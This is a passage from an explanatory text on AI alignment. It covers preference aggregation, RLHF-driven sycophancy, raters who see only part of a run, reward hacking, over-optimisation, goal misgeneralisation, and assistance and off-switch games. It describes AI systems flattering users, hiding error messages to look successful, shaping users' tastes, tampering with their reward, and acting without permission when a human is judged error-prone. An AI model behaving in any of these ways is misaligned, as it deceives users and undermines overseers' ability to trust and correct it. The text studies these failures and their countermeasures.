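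In the college example, the assistant could show grant information to the students who want it. Personalisation also reduces the incentive to lie, since misreporting your preferences to a system that serves only you mostly gets you worse answers. But a low-income student who hasn't yet given any feedback may still get answers that suit the majority.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that fits a small set of reward functions whose combined votes match how the raters split on each pair of answers. It doesn't sort people into groups or identify individuals. With these reward functions, a system could show several answers side by side, let the user choose between policies, or pick one at random so that minority views sometimes appear.

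Some decisions can't be personalised. The 100 people who disagree about dividing coins still need one rule, and so do the users of an assistant that might help one person harm another. Personalisation can also reinforce people's existing beliefs by narrowing the information they see, and some researchers have called for limits on it.

### Should preferences be the starting point?

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025) that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy combined preferences at all. They propose that it follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system negotiate and agree on those norms.

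The college example shows the appeal of this idea. We expect an admissions adviser to tell students about financial aid, even if most of them would rather skip that part. High-income students might accept this as a rule for advisers because it inconveniences them little, even though they would pick the answer without financial aid whenever they compared two. People can also discuss the reason for a norm, whereas a comparison doesn't show whether the rater enjoyed an answer or thought it was what an assistant ought to say.

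The case for aggregation is that people also disagree about norms. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI system itself comes from combining people's preferences over principles. Voting gives a result even when negotiation fails, and its rules are explicit enough that mathematicians can prove what can go wrong. A negotiation may favour whoever has the least to lose by walking away, and it can leave out anyone who wasn't invited.

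Norms can run into the same problems if a developer trains one reward model on judgments about several principles. The principles then take the place of voters, and problems with near-duplicates and violations of unanimity are possible again. Norms seem most useful for ruling out answers or requiring certain information, as with the grant. If A and B are both acceptable answers from an assistant, the norms of its role won't settle the 51–49 dispute, and the developer still needs a way to choose between them or a reason to offer both.

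## How do systems end up pursuing the wrong objective?

After a developer has decided whose preferences count and how to combine them, a system can still end up pursuing the wrong objective in three ways. The people judging its behavior may favor something the developer doesn't want, the reward model may fail to learn what those people favor, or the policy may learn to pursue something other than what the reward model scores highly. Each failure can happen without the other two.

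When a chatbot does something its developer didn't want, the developer can help locate the fault by asking the raters to judge the behaviour again under the original conditions, and by checking what score the reward model gives it.

| Fault | Do the raters still favour the behaviour? | Does the reward model score it highly? |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback rewards the wrong thing | Yes | Yes |
| The reward model learned the wrong thing | No | Yes |
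| The policy learned the wrong goal | No | No |

If the feedback is wrong, only someone with more time, knowledge or access than the raters will notice. If the raters and the reward model both score the behaviour poorly, the policy may not be good enough yet. It has learned the wrong goal only if it skilfully pursues a different one.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide these problems into two kinds. *Goal misspecification* means that the stated goal allows behaviour nobody intended. It covers faults in both the feedback and the reward model. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that a system behaves as intended in training and testing but has learned a goal that later diverges from the intended one, which can happen even when the goal was perfectly specified.

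### Feedback that rewards agreement

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. For example, if a user writes "I think the answer is B" above a question whose answer is C, a sycophantic model answers B.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on comparisons makes this more common. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model agrees with a false belief. Let $m_{\text{agree}}$ and $m_{\text{correct}}$ be the averages of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over its agreeing and correcting answers. The closed form for the best policy then gives

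$$P(\text{agree after training}) = \frac{p\,m_{\text{agree}}}{p\,m_{\text{agree}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{correct}}}$$

so sycophancy increases exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $m_{\text{correct}}$.

A slight bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. The reward gap between the two is then $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or 0.20. If all agreeing answers score the same and so do all corrections, training raises agreement to 34% at $\alpha = 1$ and to 76% at $\alpha = 0.1$. If 55% of raters preferred the correction instead, training at $\alpha = 0.1$ would cut agreement to 5%.

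The average reward doesn't always determine whether agreement rises or falls. Suppose every correction scores 1, 99% of agreeing answers score 0, and the other 1% are charming enough to score 3. At $\alpha = 1$, agreement falls from 30% to 16%. At $\alpha = 0.2$, it rises to 99%, because the policy writes the charming answers almost every time.

To find out how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used *best-of-N* sampling, which generates $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher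 average score and fell on the others.

This experiment tested reward models, so it can't show by itself that the raters were at fault. But Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a deployed model's behaviour on training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

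Raters might reward agreement because it feels kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter a lot, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is, but don't test this.

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the base model through each later stage of training. Earlier studies mostly counted how often a suggestion changed a model's answer, which doesn't separate how strongly the suggestion affects the model from how firmly the model held its answer.

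Yao and colleagues measure firmness as the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a particular wrong answer 5%, for a firmness of 2.8. A user then suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 50% and 30%. Firmness falls by 2.3, to 0.5, but the model still gives the right answer. The same drop would have changed an answer that started with a firmness of 2.

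With this measure, they found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Some of this deference is reasonable, since professors are usually right about their subject. Giving way in conversation developed with later training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models largely kept their answers, while every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did. Some of those versions had so far been trained only on demonstrations, so training on comparisons can't be the whole cause.

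When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. That looks more like complying than reconsidering the evidence. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions, so larger commercial systems may behave differently.

The most direct countermeasure is to subtract a penalty $k$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

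$$k = \max\left(0,\; \alpha \ln \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

In the example where 55% of raters favour agreement, $k$ is 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' bias and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy with a simpler penalty of the same kind, using best-of-N sampling.

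Both penalties need a reliable way to detect agreement. A policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The smallest penalty also leaves the original 30% alone, including any deference the base model learned from its training text.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In early experiments with human feedback, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to move between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging the clips. Asking the same people again, with the same camera, would not have revealed the problem.

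*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem through the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A log without errors could mean that the assistant did nothing, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. A rater who sees a clean log and thinks the assistant is equally likely to have done nothing or hidden a failure estimates the outcome's value at −1.5. With $\beta = 1$, they prefer the clean log to the visible error 62% of the time, so training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. A rater who thinks there is a 90% chance of a hidden failure estimates −2.7 and prefers the visible error 67% of the time.

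For the general result, let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward a policy really earns, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average that raters would estimate from what they see. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, provided that what raters see doesn't depend on chance. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate a run, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate one. Then

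$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

The policy that RLHF finds looks at least as good to the raters as the truly best policy. If it is really worse, the left-hand side must be larger for it, so its $E^+$ must be higher or its $E^-$ lower than the best policy's. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better by increasing the overestimate, and *overjustification* when a policy gives up real value to reduce the underestimate, for example by cluttering the log with detail to show how much work it did. They prove that a policy that is best by the raters' estimates but not in reality must do at least one of these.

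Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies as evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge in practice when raters have limited information or time. They also cite documentation for the 2024 model o1, in which OpenAI reports that o1 sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out important information. That report doesn't establish that poorly informed raters were the cause.

One countermeasure is to account for what the raters see and believe. Small proof-of-concept experiments by Lang and colleagues suggest that this can improve performance. However, it requires knowing how raters interpret what they see, and even that may not be enough. In the example, the system would learn that "nothing happened" and "hidden failure" average −1.5 in value. Values of 0 and −3 give that average, but so do −2 and −1, and under the second pair the assistant should hide the error. Lang and colleagues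 prove that other comparisons resolve this ambiguity only in some cases, and that the remaining ambiguity can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad policies.

Showing raters the full record would remove the problem at its source, but a complete log may have thousands of lines.

### Systems that influence their raters

A system may also be able to change what raters believe or want. Lang and colleagues leave this out of their analysis but give the example of a system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing.

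A system can also score higher by changing people's tastes. Suppose an app recommends one article a day for 30 days and is trained to maximize the total of a user's ratings. The user initially rates careful articles 3 and sensational ones 2, but after ten sensational articles, they rate sensational articles 5 and careful ones 1. Recommending only careful articles gives a total of 90, while recommending only sensational ones gives 10 × 2 + 20 × 5 = 120, even though the user's original tastes would put those sensational articles at only 60.

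An app that trained on each day's rating separately would recommend the careful article every time, because 3 is more than 2. Limiting how far ahead a system plans is therefore one possible countermeasure. But the limit would also stop the app from recommending a difficult subject that the user would come to love. It also isn't obvious that the user's original tastes are the right standard, since people often value tastes they have acquired. This example is invented, so it doesn't show how well the limit would work on real people.

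When a program rather than a person computes the reward, the equivalent problem is *reward tampering*, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that computes it. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI developer observed one model attempting this in 2024. Such tampering is evidence that models can learn to interfere with how they are scored, but not that they can manipulate people.

### Reward models that learn the wrong cue

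A reward model can learn the wrong objective even from careful, well-informed judgments. Suppose raters prefer complete answers, and complete answers are usually longer. If raters prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, a reward model that only counted words would predict 80% of their judgments correctly. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their contractors' choices less accurately than that, so a reward model could predict held-out comparisons well and still have learned to reward length instead of completeness.

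The same kind of cue misled the driving imitator that relied on the brake light. With a reward model, the damage occurs during reinforcement learning, when the policy learns to make answers longer without making them more complete. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padded answers, sycophantic agreement and made-up reasoning as strategies that together widen the gap between the learned reward and the true one.

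A developer can check whether the fault lies in the reward model by having both the raters and the model compare a concise answer with a padded version of it. If only the reward model prefers the padded version, it has learned the wrong cue. If the raters prefer the padded version too, the problem is in the feedback. GPT-4 favored padded summaries when the prompt asking it to judge them was poorly worded.

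Developers can try to counter a known cue by adding such pairs to the training data. For unknown cues, they can train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently. In a 2023 paper, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If length predicts the judgments well, every model can learn to reward it, and the models will then agree on the wrong answer.

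### Over-optimisation

Even a reward model whose errors are random will overrate the answers that a policy picks. Suppose each answer's score is its true reward plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has a score of about 4.6 but a true reward of only about 2.3. The other half of the score is error, because choosing the highest score also selects for positive errors.

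In that example, the true reward still rises as $N$ grows. It can fall if errors are larger for unusual answers, which the reward model has seen less often. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this decline. Measuring true reward with people would have required an enormous number of judgments, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, then optimised against the proxies. As the policy moved away from the starting model, the gold reward first rose, then levelled off and fell. For best-of-N sampling, their curve had the form

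$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. Beyond that point, more optimisation makes the answers worse by the gold model's standard.

According to the 2026 survey, DPO and related methods, which don't use a reward model, also deteriorate in a similar way when the policy moves far from its starting model.

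Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is at most about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

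The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within $K$ of its starting model can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information is. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. In this simplified model the data give no information about any other answer, so the policy's expected reward can't exceed that of the best of $2pM$ random draws. If rewards are normally distributed, that limit grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

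A developer should therefore let $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. If $K$ is smaller, the policy learns less than the data allows, and if it is larger, the policy risks over-optimisation. This limit on $K$ rises slowly with more data. With 500 times as many comparisons, $K$ can grow by only $\ln 500$, or about 6.2, whereas choosing the best of 8,192 answers already takes $K$ to about 8.0.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its judgments. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally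 well (99.0%), so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern persisted when noise reversed about a third of the judgments.

Limiting the KL divergence is the standard countermeasure to over-optimisation, and this result indicates how the limit should change with more data. Developers can't easily use it to calculate the limit, because $p$ is hard to measure. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and no people took part. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and policy training for future work.

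### When is an imperfect reward safe to optimise?

A stricter approach would be to use only a reward that can't mislead the policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. A true reward $r$ and a proxy $\tilde r$ are *hackable* if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi) < J_{\tilde r}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi')$$

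where $J$ is the average total reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the proxy but makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the value of cleaning each room, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen |
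| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

Leaving out details is safe here only if the details together matter less than anything the proxy includes. If the robot can act at random, leaving them out is unsafe even then. For example, with the proxy that ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy gives the worse policy a higher reward.

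Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. They call a pair of rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. If every policy is available, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, and when two non-constant linear functions rank policies differently, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

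Almost every learned reward is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, so the definition can't separate dangerous rewards from useful ones. They conclude that learned rewards may be better used as training aids than as goals to optimise, but they acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It identifies rewards whose optimisation could go wrong, but doesn't measure how likely that is.

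*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition of reward hacking. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but optimising the proxy gives a worse true result than that policy. In a traffic example, average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy that maximises average speed is reward hacking if it does worse on the true reward than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy avoids hacking in this sense under certain conditions.

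Neither definition measures how bad the result is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares the result of deploying a system with what would happen if nobody deployed it, and with what would happen in a world unrelated to human preferences, without the benefits of past human activity. If those two outcomes are worth 100 and 0, a robot that breaks a vase might lower the value to 99.9, which is harmful but not catastrophic. A system that lowered it to 20 would undo most of what makes the world good for people.

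### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct everywhere. The best-known example comes from a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it ignored the coin.

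During training, getting the coin and reaching the end always earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor learning one goal over the other. On the new levels, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but didn't pursue the intended goal of getting the coin. This wasn't reward hacking, because the agent earned nothing for reaching the end without the coin. The failure also didn't involve human preferences, because the game's code supplied the reward.

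*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure by moving the coin in 2% of training levels. But Langosco's group had to know which wrong goal to guard against. In a more complicated environment, the situations where the two goals call for different actions may be very rare, and they may also be unknown.

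### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for those situations automatically. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is best for the wrong goal can do substantially worse than possible on the right one. A policy's *regret* in a level is the reward it misses there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

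Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training levels. Suppose one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, meaning that a policy with the wrong goal earns less reward there than one with the right goal. The policy with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could easily produce it. If 90% of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing and it loses at least 0.8 in each, it loses at least 0.72 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an outcome is possible whenever the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training, but their theorem doesn't show how likely it is.

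*Minimax regret* training instead minimises the regret on the worst possible mix of levels:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret on it. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum therefore loses at most 0.01 on any mix of these levels, however rare or common the distinguishing ones are. This rules out goal misgeneralisation within the given set of levels.

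The practical versions approximate the worst mix with a second algorithm that keeps a store of levels:

1. Generate new levels and estimate the policy's regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret.
3. Train the policy on the stored levels and update the estimates.
4. In the more advanced method, called ACCEL, also make small random edits to the stored levels and keep the results that have high regret.

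Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games with an automated reward. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce, so a policy could learn to collect far more keys than it could use.

With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner game with 1% of distinguishing levels, and some needed fewer. ACCEL did best when a program calculated each level's highest possible reward exactly. It then learned the right goal in all three games with every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down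 to 0.001%.

For most real tasks, no program can calculate the highest possible reward. The usual substitute is the best result the policy has achieved in the level, which is too low if the policy has never done well there. In the key game, using this substitute made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. The methods also work poorly if no distinguishing level appears. In a further experiment, ACCEL overcame this problem only when its random edits could create such levels. These experiments used small mazes, and building a generator that covers the situations a language model might meet would be much harder.

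Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels where the two goals diverge. A reward model is least reliable in those levels, because people have judged few examples. If it wrongly gives a high score to some strange behaviour, a policy that behaves sensibly will appear to have high regret. The algorithm will then select more levels of that kind and train the policy to behave strangely.

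## Does it help if the system stays unsure of the goal and asks?

Most of the methods described so far finish learning the goal before the system starts work, so any mistake in the goal goes uncorrected. A system could instead stay unsure of what the person wants and keep learning while it helps.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a person and a robot as two players on the same side. The person knows the goal, written $\theta$. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible goal. Both players act, both see what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. The best pair of policies maximises

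$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the robot's. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

The shared reward in an assistance game means that the robot's objective is always to increase the person's reward. If someone's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot learns to fetch them a cup. A robot that learned the person's reward function and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

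The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate bonus for either. IRL normally assumes that people act as they would if no robot were watching, but that behavior may not be the best demonstration. For example, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to show a robot where the spare coffee is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.52$, so the person slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

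| The person makes | Value of their items | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | θ is above 0.5, and 0.75 on average | 90 paperclips | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ is about 0.5 | 50 of each | 51.00 |

Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. With the robot watching, they do better to make one of each, which loses 0.04 points but makes the robot's response worth 3.2 points more. Making one of each is better whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

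The paper also compares two demonstrations on a grid with two areas of high reward. A demonstrator who took the most rewarding path mainly taught the robot where the best spot was. A demonstration designed for teaching went through both areas and improved the robot's estimate of the reward. Designers should therefore expect people to behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. An algorithm that doesn't allow for this may wrongly infer that a person prefers a detour they took only to teach the robot.

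### Reading an action as a signal

If people choose actions partly to inform the robot, the robot can learn more by assuming that they do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how much difference this can make, using a block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

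Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out 80% sure that they want B. The person places a block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted B would do this half the time, so its probability for A becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The robot still considers B more likely and puts its block on top. Starting with a block on top wouldn't have helped, because that rules out A. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3, nothing the person does will get A built.

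A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person has considered how it will respond. Someone who wanted B would have put the first block on top, since that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side means A. If people were perfectly reliable, the robot could identify the goal from one block, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works without any loss to the person in a certain class of games, and that a computer can find the solution quickly.

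However, the result depends on how reliable people are. In a version of their model where the robot expects some randomness in its own response, a side block raises the probability of A from 20% to 71% if the person has $\beta = 5$. With $\beta = 1$ it rises only to 31%, and the robot still builds B. The robot can also make a new mistake, building A for someone who wants B but starts at the side without thinking about the robot. Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are easier to steer even with an inaccurate model of the person, but they haven't tested this with people.

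### The off-switch game

A robot with a goal normally has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would leave its off switch alone. Their robot can act immediately and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person can tell which, but the robot can't. Switching off is worth 0.

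| The robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring is better because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring is never worse than the other two options if the person judges perfectly, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot keeps its off switch because the person's decision contains information about what the person wants. If the switch shut the robot down at random, as a power cut would, the shutdown would contain no such information, and the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch enabled.

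Now suppose the person makes the wrong call with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-e) \times 10 \;-\; 0.4\,e \times 10 \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

This equals the value of acting, 2, when $e = 0.4$. Above that error rate, the robot does better to act without permission. More generally, if the action is good with probability $p$, and $p$ is at least 0.5, acting is worth $20p - 10$ and deferring is worth $10p - 10e$. Deferring is at least as good when

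$$e \le 1 - p$$

In this example, the robot should defer only if the person is at least as likely to be right as the robot is. A robot that is certain about the action should defer only to someone who never errs.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the paper models this with the Boltzmann rule. If $\beta = 0.1$, the person misjudges an action worth ±10 about 27% of the time, and deferring is worth 3.3. When $\beta$ falls below about 0.04, deferring is worse than acting without asking.

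Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a good idea of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

### Treating a written goal as evidence

The same uncertainty can protect against mistakes in a hand-written reward function. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, develops the idea from the vacuum robot example that a written formula is only evidence about the true reward. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell describes a robot whose designer imagined only grass, dirt and gold. The formula sends the robot towards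 the gold, mostly along the dirt, with shortcuts across the grass when they are worthwhile. The robot then encounters a kind of ground the designer never considered.

If $\tilde r$ is the written formula, $r$ is the true reward and $M$ is the environment the engineer had in mind, the method assumes that

$$P(\tilde r \mid r, M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, J_r(\pi_{\tilde r}; M)\big)$$

where $J_r(\pi_{\tilde r}; M)$ is the true reward that a robot following the written formula would earn in $M$. If $M$ contains no ice, this probability is the same however good or bad ice is. The formula therefore reveals nothing about ice, even if it happens to give ice a score of zero.

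Suppose the robot can either cross the ice or take a detour that loses 3 points. A robot that takes the formula literally crosses. If the robot considers it equally likely that ice is harmless or loses 20 points, crossing loses 10 points on average, so it takes the detour. If the worse possibility were a loss of only 4 points, the average loss would be 2 and the robot would cross. The robot's caution therefore depends on its prior beliefs about things nobody mentioned. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that in experiments, inverse reward design reduced the chance of undesirable behaviour from misspecified rewards.

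### When is a question worth asking?

A robot that defers on everything is annoying. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell gives the example of Clippy, the animated paperclip in 1990s Microsoft Word. It always went away when told to, but it offered help so often that it became a joke.

In decision theory, the *value of information* is the expected improvement in what the system does once it has the answer to a question. A question is worth asking if this improvement outweighs the time and trouble it causes. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure which of two trains a user wants. The right ticket is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and being asked a question is a loss of 0.1 to the user. If the ticket is non-refundable, buying it immediately has an expected value of 0.7 and asking first has a value of 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong choice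 at a loss of only 0.1, buying immediately has an expected value of $1 - 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.97$, so the assistant should buy without asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to language models. Its method, REVOIR, has a model list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is enough to justify asking.

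A common alternative is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most, but some uncertainty doesn't affect what the system should do. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer any of eight cup colours, but there is only one cup in the house. Asking about colour yields three bits of information and asking whether they want tea or coffee yields at most one, yet only the question about the drink is useful.

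Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers similar in quality to REVOIR's, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. A method that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR.

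In a test with a smaller model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers, while the other methods needed more. Giving general-purpose reasoning models more time to reason didn't make them ask more questions. Above a low level of effort, they asked very few and seemed to spend the extra reasoning on composing an answer.

All the users in these tests were language models. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about which answers to accept in 72 of 89 cases, but that doesn't show how real people would respond to the questions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful because it leads to a better one.

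Simulated users can also cause problems during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for the information it gained from a simulated user. The simulated user revealed another detail whenever the agent asked if there was anything to add, so the agent learned to keep asking that question. Because a reward for asking questions is also a proxy, the agent could exploit it, and the researchers had to make the simulated user stricter during training.

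### Choosing which demonstrations to request

A robot can also ask for demonstrations in particular situations, which is useful when dangerous situations are rare in ordinary recordings or the person has limited time. What it should request depends on whether it needs to know the reward or only to behave well. To choose between the walker's dry route A and muddy route B, it needs to know only whether avoiding mud is worth more than four minutes to her, not exactly how many minutes it is worth.

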